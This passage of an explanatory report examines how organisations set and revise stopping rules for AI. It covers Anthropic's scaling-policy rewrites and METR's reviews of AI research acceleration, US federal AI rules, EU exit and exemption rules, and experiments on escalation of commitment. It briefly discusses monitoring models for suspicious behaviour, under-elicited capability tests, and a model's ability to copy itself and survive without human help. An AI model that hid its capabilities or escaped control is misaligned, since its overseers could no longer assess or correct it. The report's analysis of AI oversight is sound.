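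Like the council's purchase, the policy depended on forecasts. Anthropic had to assume that tests would show when a model crossed a threshold, and that it could build the next set of safeguards in time. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary rules would help build support for regulation, so that a careful company would not have to stop alone.

### Revisions before the rewrite

| Version | Date | Main changes |
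|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set the safety levels and promised a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; replaced fixed tests with a written case that a model was far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand |
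| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral promise to pause; added public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.3 | April to May 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; gave an oversight trust more say over outside reviews; revised a weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold |

Problems appeared first with the forecast about testing. Anthropic had promised tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and run some tests without basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, which could make the model look less capable than it was.

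Version 2.0 dealt with these problems by relying less on fixed tests. A written case can draw on more evidence than a test chosen a year earlier, but it leaves more to the judgement of the company writing it.

The policy did constrain Anthropic in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had no proof that the model would, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate on filters that block dangerous requests, and believes Anthropic's protection against such misuse would otherwise have been weaker.

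This episode is the best evidence that the rule changed what the company did. The rule worked without a clear test result because it required Anthropic to show that the risk was low. But the safeguards were ready in time, so the episode did not test whether Anthropic would keep its promise to pause.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had also made the safeguards easier to meet. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees who could steal it added little to that danger. This argument is reasonable, but Karnofsky also writes that protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, so the company had a practical motive too.

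### The rewrite of February 2026

The next safeguards looked much harder to build. Staff generally understood ASL-4 to mean protecting models from state-backed thieves. By early 2026 Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to provide it by then were to pause development, possibly for years, or to prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

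Testing was also becoming less conclusive. On 10 February Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later it released version 3.0 of the policy.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." In place of the old promise, it publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover some models used only internally, which the company did not previously have to assess in this way.

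The main reason Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives for the change is that the danger to the world depends on what every leading developer does. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

The hope for regulation was only partly fulfilled. According to GovAI, company policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky complained that regulation had not come close to requiring a pause or particular ambitious safeguards.

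### Would a lone pause help?

If Anthropic were four months ahead of its nearest rival and paused for a year, the next, more dangerous model would arrive four months later than it otherwise would have. For the remaining eight months of the pause, only the rival would have such a model, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Whether the pause did any good would depend on what people did with the four months and how much weaker the rival's safeguards were.

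A pause might also persuade governments to act, though Karnofsky doubts that it would if it came when the old policy required it. He describes a wide grey zone in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Nine months after the ASL-3 decision, and after a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk from weapons was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist and encourage its competitors.

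The weakness of this reasoning is that every leading laboratory can use it. If each continues because the others would, none stops, even if all would prefer that everyone stop. Karnofsky replies that some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so a promise to pause would not persuade them to pause too. Neither side had much evidence, because no leading laboratory had tried a long pause.

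Rules written in 2023 could also misdirect effort. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards. Karnofsky worries that the ASL-3 security standard drew attention to model theft and away from many smaller improvements that would have protected the company more generally.

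His most interesting argument is that the threat of a pause distorted the measurements. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged Anthropic, so he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result. But any exit criterion has this weakness if the exit would harm the people who take the measurement, as it would have harmed Robodebt's officials. One remedy is to make the consequence milder. Another is to have somebody else take the measurement, which would have allowed Anthropic to keep the promise.

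Critics of the rewrite argue that a promise to stop matters only when stopping is unattractive. They say a company has not constrained itself if it keeps the promise while its models are harmless and removes it when the safeguards prove too difficult. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, similarly predicted that a laboratory whose model crossed an individual threshold in a seemingly harmless way would move the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He would rather the laboratory honoured it even then.

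Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. But he thinks a company that had made the promise for show would have abandoned it at the critical moment, and that it was better to explain the change openly beforehand.

### What OpenAI does about rivals

OpenAI had already revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025 so that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has to confirm first that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

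Anthropic has reversed its starting position and now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong case for safety or no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic must then match their precautions before continuing.

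The two approaches differ most when the companies don't know what their rivals are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI's requirements stay in force until it can point to a rival's dangerous release, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors' models. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. OpenAI's default is stricter, but OpenAI decides for itself whether its exception applies and, like Anthropic, can rewrite its framework.

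### The threshold for AI research

The most important threshold now concerns AI that speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic fears this could bring on all the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

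Doubling the overall rate of progress can require more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and better algorithms make it three times as effective, so overall progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling that rate means making two years of progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

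Researchers would have to speed up by even more, because they also need computing power for their experiments. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the required speedup at about four to nine times, and perhaps ten once the easy discoveries have gone. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times from internal models.

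The wording of version 3.0 could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified the rate of progress. If it had chosen productivity, and if Cotra's estimate is even roughly right, its researchers would have passed the threshold long before November.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, narrowed the definition further. Steady progress no longer counts, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect the start of a process in which AI improvements lead to further improvements, and that this had proved hard to define.

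### METR's reviews and the November announcement

In May, METR (2026), an outside reviewer, judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and poorly framed to provide much evidence.

The next report covered models in use on 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's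 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR also made its own estimate, which Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

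Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on redacted material.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic declared in a revised prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected.

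Acting on an expectation allows an earlier response than waiting for measurements. Benchmark results appear only after the research that produced the models, and Anthropic admitted in the same prospectus that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. However, readers have even less evidence for checking a private forecast than a private measurement.

### What meeting the threshold requires

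At this threshold, Anthropic plans to keep detailed records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of how its models behave. If it redacts important evidence from a risk report on a model past the threshold, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment.

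Anthropic had launched the security research by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed another of the goals, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months early. This gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies get more done with achievable goals than with distant ones, although a company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones.

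The stricter safeguards for this threshold are only recommendations to the industry. They include security that even leading states would struggle to defeat, and a strong argument that nobody inside the company, including its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe.

The consequences would probably have been much greater under version 2.2. Its higher AI research threshold also concerned a dramatic acceleration of progress, and Karnofsky understood that Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had passed it. The old wording applied to a model's abilities rather than to a forecast about future ones, so the November announcement might not have triggered it immediately. Even so, Anthropic removed the promise less than nine months before announcing that a similar threshold had been met.

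The announcement also fits Karnofsky's argument about distorted measurements. Anthropic was more willing to report a positive finding once such a finding no longer forced it to stop. Critics can read the same events as showing that Anthropic admits to crossing a threshold only when the admission has few consequences for the company.

### Learning or escalation

A company might rewrite a stopping rule because it has learned from experience or because it is escalating its commitment to building ever more capable models. It could give plausible reasons in either case. To tell these apart, it helps to ask who made the decision, what evidence they had, and whether they had stated in advance what would justify a revision.

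Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, but does not need the trust's consent. The board therefore has the final say on the policy while also answering for the business that a pause would harm. Karnofsky had promoted the original approach and was now arguing against it, so he is not an obvious case of self-justification. He began pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before it happened, so it was not a sudden response to one bad test.

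Some parts of the rewrite had better evidence than others. Anthropic had learned from more than two years of testing that capability thresholds were hard to measure, and from work on ASL-3 how difficult the next level of security would be. But the central argument was about what rivals would do during a pause, a situation that Anthropic acknowledged "has not yet arisen." It changed the rule because of a forecast about its competitors, having adopted it partly because of a more hopeful one.

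Anthropic named one ground for revision in earlier versions of the policy, saying it might loosen key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. METR had suggested in 2023 that a company using such an exception should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote the policy without using the exception, and maintained that the risk from its current models was low. It had not listed unclear tests or unattainable safeguards as grounds for dropping the pause.

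In the Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it will try not to make its new goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. Dropping the pause partly because ASL-4 was out of reach would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

What Anthropic learned is a good explanation for the changes to testing and reporting, which have exposed the company to public criticism from METR that it could have avoided. It is a weaker explanation for removing the pause altogether, because Anthropic could have kept a pause with a narrower trigger, or let the trust or an outside body decide when the pause applied.

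On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Version 3.4 of the policy did not require the pause, and Karnofsky had not believed that a policy like this one would make any leading company pause for long. But holding back releases need not slow the internal research that METR had measured. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page two days later. It sets no conditions for ending a voluntary pause, so the company can resume releases whenever it judges that its safeguards have caught up.

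## Legal duties to review, stop or plan an exit

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because its own board had the final say over the policy. Legal duties might hold where a voluntary promise fails, because an organisation cannot as easily rewrite a law or a government-wide rule. American federal agencies had until April 2026 to bring their riskiest AI systems up to a minimum standard or switch them off. Financial firms in the European Union must plan in advance how they would leave important technology contracts. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, exempts many systems already in use from its strictest rules as long as their design stays largely the same.

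### The American rule

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the American rule in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers existing systems as well as new ones, so an agency could not avoid the rule by having deployed early. The main duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services such as housing and credit. The procedure has four steps:

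1. The agency decides whether a use is high-impact. OMB presumes that some uses are, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and hiring. An official who thinks one of these does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.
2. The agency tests the system and writes an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the existing process and lists costs and any expected savings. A colleague who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
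3. While the system is in use, the agency monitors it, trains its operators, provides human oversight, lets people appeal where appropriate and collects feedback.
4. Within 365 days, by 3 April 2026, the agency had to document that it was doing all this. It must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply.

The impact assessment is the best protection against a mistaken forecast, because it records the forecast and sets a schedule for checking it. But an agency's duty to stop using a system depends mainly on whether the agency has followed the procedure. OMB also wants agencies to have a plan for discontinuing AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but lets them decide what that level is. A system that saved half of what its agency expected could therefore stay in use for years if the agency followed the procedure.

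A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The annual renewal works somewhat like default expiry, but the second ground favours systems that an agency already depends on, because the more work a system handles, the easier it is to argue that the agency can't interrupt it.

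Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them. This lets agencies learn from small trials, but OMB set no maximum size or length. The memorandum also excludes national security systems and software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt, which averaged incomes by a fixed rule, would probably have been excluded.

### What agencies did by the deadline

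Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 of them as high-impact and finds that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk. Agencies began publishing their inventories of these uses in January, so the figure mostly describes the situation before the deadline.

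FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table shows some of the results.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use; had paused or stopped any use that fell short, but gave no number |
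| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards; its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
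| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had not published an updated inventory or replied |

The record is too incomplete to count how many systems across the government were brought into compliance or stopped. The identifiable changes are five uses retired or moved back and three relabelled. The rule may not have caused all five, because agencies often retire systems for ordinary reasons. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that roughly 9 percent of all uses in the 2025 inventory had already ended. The 90 completed entries at Veterans Affairs are encouraging, but completed forms are weaker evidence than an outside inspection.

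Agencies rarely used waivers. The Department of Energy had one, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not class the tool as high-impact. A use that is not high-impact needs no waiver, so changing a system's label was an easier way to avoid the requirements. In the 2025 inventory, agencies classed 110 uses as not high-impact even though OMB presumed they were. Brookings also found 32 uses that counted as risky under the Biden administration's rules in 2024 but no longer did in 2025. Nine of them were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

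Some of this relabelling was probably right. The two uses at the Department of Energy were versions of Copilot, Microsoft's general office assistant, which few people would treat as the basis for a decision about someone's rights. But most government AI informs a person who then decides, so an agency can say that almost any system only supports decisions. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI was part of the decision-making process.

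In hiring, the wording of the definition affects which AI tools count as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI used in pre-employment screening is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category.

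The people who decide whether a use is high-impact would have to do the extra work, or lose the system, if they applied the label honestly. Karnofsky saw the same weakness in Anthropic's thresholds. M-25-21 requires an independent reviewer, but only after the agency has accepted that a use is high-impact. An outside check on the label itself would help. The Small Business Administration, for example, had reported no high-impact uses. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general has since called for better classification.

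### Lock-in clauses in American contracts

OMB's companion memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), requires AI contracts to include, where applicable, terms that keep the cost of changing supplier from becoming prohibitive. Such terms can require the supplier to pass on its knowledge and make its prices transparent, let the agency move data and models elsewhere, and give the agency rights to code produced under the contract. OMB also suggests favouring bidders that neither insist on minimum spending nor offer discounts in return for exclusivity.

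The rules apply to contracts that agencies put out to tender from about the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them after that date. An extension is a good time to add exit terms, because a supplier that wants it has a reason to accept them.

The duties become weaker later in a contract's life. Agencies "should", where practicable, set criteria for when to stop using a system, such as changes in cost, need or performance. They should start arranging to transfer data once they have decided not to extend the contract. OMB does not require them to prepare an alternative, keep staff who could run it or rehearse a move beforehand. An agency could therefore end up like the NHS with Palantir, with good contractual rights but no replacement.

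OMB wanted agencies to share what they learned, including useful contract clauses, through a common online library. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, had no process for collecting these lessons, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). When one agency discovers which lock-in clauses fail, other agencies may therefore not find out.

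### Exit strategies in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, goes further on preparation. Its exit rules cover outside technology services that support a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or ability to obey the law. An AI model that a bank rents to screen payments for fraud would normally be covered.

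Before signing such a contract, the firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It then needs an exit strategy that covers the supplier failing, the service getting worse or the contract ending early. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its customers a worse service. Article 28 requires it to identify alternatives and to plan how it would remove its data and move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. The contract must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

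More detailed EU rules require a documented exit plan for each contract. The plan must be based on plausible scenarios, and its timetable must fit the contract's notice and termination terms. The timetable requirement addresses the problem the NHS had with its 90-day notice period.

Firms must also test their exit plans "sufficiently" and review them periodically. The Act lets each firm choose a method in proportion to its size and risks, so a test could be anything from a discussion to a trial migration. For a serious test of the fraud model's exit plan, the firm might export a month of payments, run them through a second supplier's model and record how long the work took and how many frauds each model caught. A discussion could miss the problem Hennessy warned about with the NHS platform, that some tools cannot move with the data.

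Financial firms keep a register of technology contracts for their supervisors, which records whether an exit plan exists and how hard the supplier would be to replace. Supervisors can use it to find missing plans and see when many firms depend on one company. But the register is poor evidence of whether a plan would work, so it remains uncertain how many firms could leave a major supplier on schedule.

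The Act also does not specify when a firm should stop using a disappointing service. A bank could keep an excellent exit plan for a system it should have abandoned years earlier, although its managers could not then justify staying by saying they were unprepared to leave.

### The AI Act's exemption for existing systems

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Companies must manage risks, document how a system works, ensure human oversight and show that it meets the Act's standards. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market or in use when these duties begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Exempt systems must still comply with the Act's bans on certain practices and with other laws, such as those on data protection.

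In July 2026, the EU postponed the starting dates of its rules for high-risk AI. The rules will now cover stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, National Law Review reports. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance harder than expected.

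The original Article 111 exempted systems introduced before 2 August 2026. The amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 tied the exemption to the new starting dates, which gives suppliers of hiring software another 16 months to qualify. The Commission also explained that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a supplier that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline could keep selling identical copies afterwards. An employer might therefore install an exempt system for the first time in 2029.

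Suppose complying would cost the maker of a hiring system €300,000. The company can launch in November 2027 or spend three more months correcting faults. Launching in November saves the €300,000 through the exemption, so the company will wait only if the extra work is worth more than that to it. The exemption can thus reward a company for deploying on an early and less reliable forecast.

Once the system is in use, the exemption makes changing it more expensive. Suppose a redesign would bring the company €200,000 by making the system more accurate. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the company also has to pay the €300,000 cost of compliance and would lose €100,000 overall, so it will probably keep the old design. If every existing system had to comply by a fixed date, the company would owe the €300,000 either way, and the redesign would be worth making.

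The exemption also affects customers who want to leave. An employer that replaces an exempt system with a newly designed one will pay the cost of compliance as part of the price. It can avoid this cost by switching to another exempt system, but those are all older designs. Some of the employer's switching cost therefore comes from the law rather than from its data or staff.

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, treat a "significant" change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as a change that the first official assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. An exempt system may never have had such an assessment, in which case its owner has no list of foreseen changes to rely on. A cautious company might put off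 even a useful repair, or keep an outdated language model in its product, for fear of ending the exemption.

### The case for the exemption

The Act's recitals justify the exemption as a way to provide legal certainty, allow time to adapt and avoid disruption. A company that followed the law when it built a system could not have designed it for rules that did not yet exist. Some of the required evidence may be impossible to produce later, for instance if nobody kept records of the training data. Withdrawing the system could also hurt people who rely on it, especially if the replacement is untested.

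Whether a refit is worth its cost also depends on how long the system will stay in use. Spending €300,000 to refit a system with two years left provides only two years of better protection, and the money might do more good in its successor. The same expense is easier to justify for a system with ten years left. Article 111 treats both systems alike, although the second, if not refitted, leaves people without the new protections for much longer.

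These are strong arguments for giving owners time, but weaker ones for an exemption with no end date. The Act uses fixed dates elsewhere. It gave existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply, and the Commission's proposal did not change that date. Under the 2026 amendments, companies whose generative AI was already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking its output as artificial. A distant deadline also gives owners legal certainty, and it stops penalising them for improving their systems, because they will have to pay for compliance anyway.

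American agencies had a firm deadline and a duty to stop, but some relabelled their systems or let the deadline pass. A European deadline for all existing systems would therefore also need regulators who could check both how companies classify their systems and whether they comply. The EU postponed its rules partly because the national arrangements for this oversight were late.

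## How to design a deployment that can be reversed

American agencies have a legal duty to switch off AI systems that break the rules, and European banks have to plan how they would leave a supplier. Neither duty determines when to stop using a system that is lawful but disappointing. An organisation has to set its own condition for stopping, make sure somebody acts on it, and keep the cost of leaving low enough that stopping makes sense. Most of the experimental evidence is about how to get somebody to act.

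### Experiments on stopping

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for making people more willing to cut their losses. Participants made an investment, learned that it was going badly and decided how much more to spend. Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the techniques in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*.

| What the experimenters did | Effect on further spending |
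|---|---|
| Had participants set minimum targets, with a change of policy if results fell short | Reduced it |
| Eased participants' worries about having to justify themselves | Reduced it |
| Told participants that others would judge how they made the decision | Reduced it |
| Had participants list the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No clear reduction |
| Told participants that their decisions revealed their ability | No clear reduction |
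| Told participants that others would judge the results of their first investment | Tended to increase it |

The pattern fits self-justification, since people spent more when they had a first choice to defend and less when the experimenters removed that pressure. But when other researchers repeated the accountability test as closely as they could, they found no effect, and they found none in a stronger version with more participants either. The popular advice to judge managers on their process rather than their results may be good for other reasons, but it is not a proven way to prevent escalation.

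Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, asked senior executives to decide whether to continue with a failing new product, and tested five remedies for the bias toward continuing. Two remedies gave the executives better information, by stressing either the uncertainty or what the money could earn elsewhere. These did little, apparently because the executives bent the information to fit their earlier choice. Asking executives to write their own stopping rule at launch also did little. Handing the decision to a new person worked best, slightly ahead of a stopping rule that somebody else had set in advance, but neither removed the bias completely.

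The two sets of experiments gave different results for rules that people set for themselves. Simonson and Staw's participants spent less after setting their own minimum targets, whereas the executives mostly kept going despite theirs. Nobody has established why, though an executive who wrote a rule may feel entitled to reinterpret it, as Anthropic's board was free to do with its promise to pause. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to have an outsider set the rule.

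A budget is the most familiar stopping rule. Chip Heath, in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), argued that people set a mental budget for a project and stop when they have used it up. In his experiments they often stopped even when the next dollar would have earned more than a dollar back. They overspent mainly when they had set no budget or found the costs hard to track. A budget can therefore stop a project, but the project may be one worth continuing. For an AI system, the budget should also cover the hours staff spend correcting the output, which rarely appear on an invoice.

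Pala and colleagues tested two simpler aids on students who had backed a supermarket strategy and then learned it was failing. Students with no help went on to invest an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of factors to monitor and €433,000 for those also given a diagram of how the factors affected one another. Only the difference between the diagram group and the group with no help was statistically significant. Information may help more than the executives' results suggest, but the students had no careers at stake.

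### Near misses and newcomers

A stopping rule can also make people more likely to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 business students a case about a company that makes car emission valves. Its new product had 23.75 percent of the market after two years. Half of the students read that the share had to be at least 25 percent, so the rule favoured stopping. The rest were given no minimum. Yet 72.6 percent of the students with the rule chose to continue, compared with 50.8 percent of those without it.

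The rule had its largest effect on students who had inherited the product. Only 35.5 percent of them continued without a rule, as one would hope of a new decision-maker, compared with 68.8 percent with it. In a second experiment, where the minimum was 10 percent and the actual share was 9.5 percent, 25 percent of newcomers continued without the rule and 56 percent continued with it.

Liang argues that the minimum became a new, easier goal. Students compared the product with a target it had nearly reached and forgot the higher one that had justified the launch. They also rated its performance as less bad. The experiments did not test a product that missed the minimum by a wide margin, or a rule that took effect unless somebody overrode it. The students were completely free to ignore the threshold, so an organisation that wants people to obey one should attach an automatic consequence to it.

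If the council replaces its manager, it should show the new one the current results before the original business case. In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) separately varied whether managers had taken part in a product launch and how optimistic they were about it at the start. Managers could persist with a failing product even if they had not taken part in its launch, because they gave too much weight to their early optimism when bad news arrived. A newcomer can pick up that optimism from a handover document.

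Evidence from real organisations supports the same conclusion but is limited. New bank executives in California wrote off more bad loans than their predecessors. Dunegan tested two of Staw and Ross's recommendations in a working organisation and found conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones, but reducing the risk of project failure did not reduce escalation.

Changing the decision-maker may be unnecessary if the organisation treats the first step as an experiment. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the first decision as an option, a small step that gave the right to continue or stop later. People who had made that first decision then took bad news more seriously and escalated their commitment less than newcomers did. Keeping the same decision-maker would help with a specialised AI system, because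 the person who launched it often understands it best. This approach depends on everyone believing from the start that stopping is a normal outcome.

### Denver airport's baggage system

*De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) traces how one organisation withdrew from a failing project. Planners of Denver's new airport had expected each airline to handle its own bags, but in 1992, with construction well under way, the city ordered an automated system for the whole airport from BAE Automated Systems. The system was meant to carry more than 1,000 bags a minute on some 3,100 computer-guided carts, according to *Cutting Your Losses*, a companion article by the same researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review.

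Denver's new airport was due to open in October 1993. In April 1994 the city invited reporters to watch a test of the airport's automated baggage system with 7,000 bags, and they saw clothes lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely and at first insisted that the system had to work before the airport could open.

By August he had changed his mind. The Los Angeles Times' *Denver Airport to Bypass Balky Baggage Mover* reported his announcement that the city would install an ordinary system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts while engineers kept repairing the automated one. Delay was costing the city about $1m a day, so the priority had shifted from fixing the baggage system to opening the airport. GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) put the airport authority's deficit, after income from the old airport, at $18m to $19m a month. The ordinary system would cost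 about $51m, so it would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by three months. The airport opened at the end of February 1995, 16 months late.

Montealegre and Keil divide the exit into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the original choice, finding an alternative and carrying out the exit. Politics mattered in the last two. Webb called the ordinary system a temporary backup so that the city did not have to admit its original decision had been wrong, and officials blamed BAE for the failure. United Airlines objected because it had ordered an automated system for its own concourse in 1991 and feared that bags might take up to 50 minutes to reach its furthest gates. The city settled the dispute by letting United work directly with BAE on a smaller version of the automated system.

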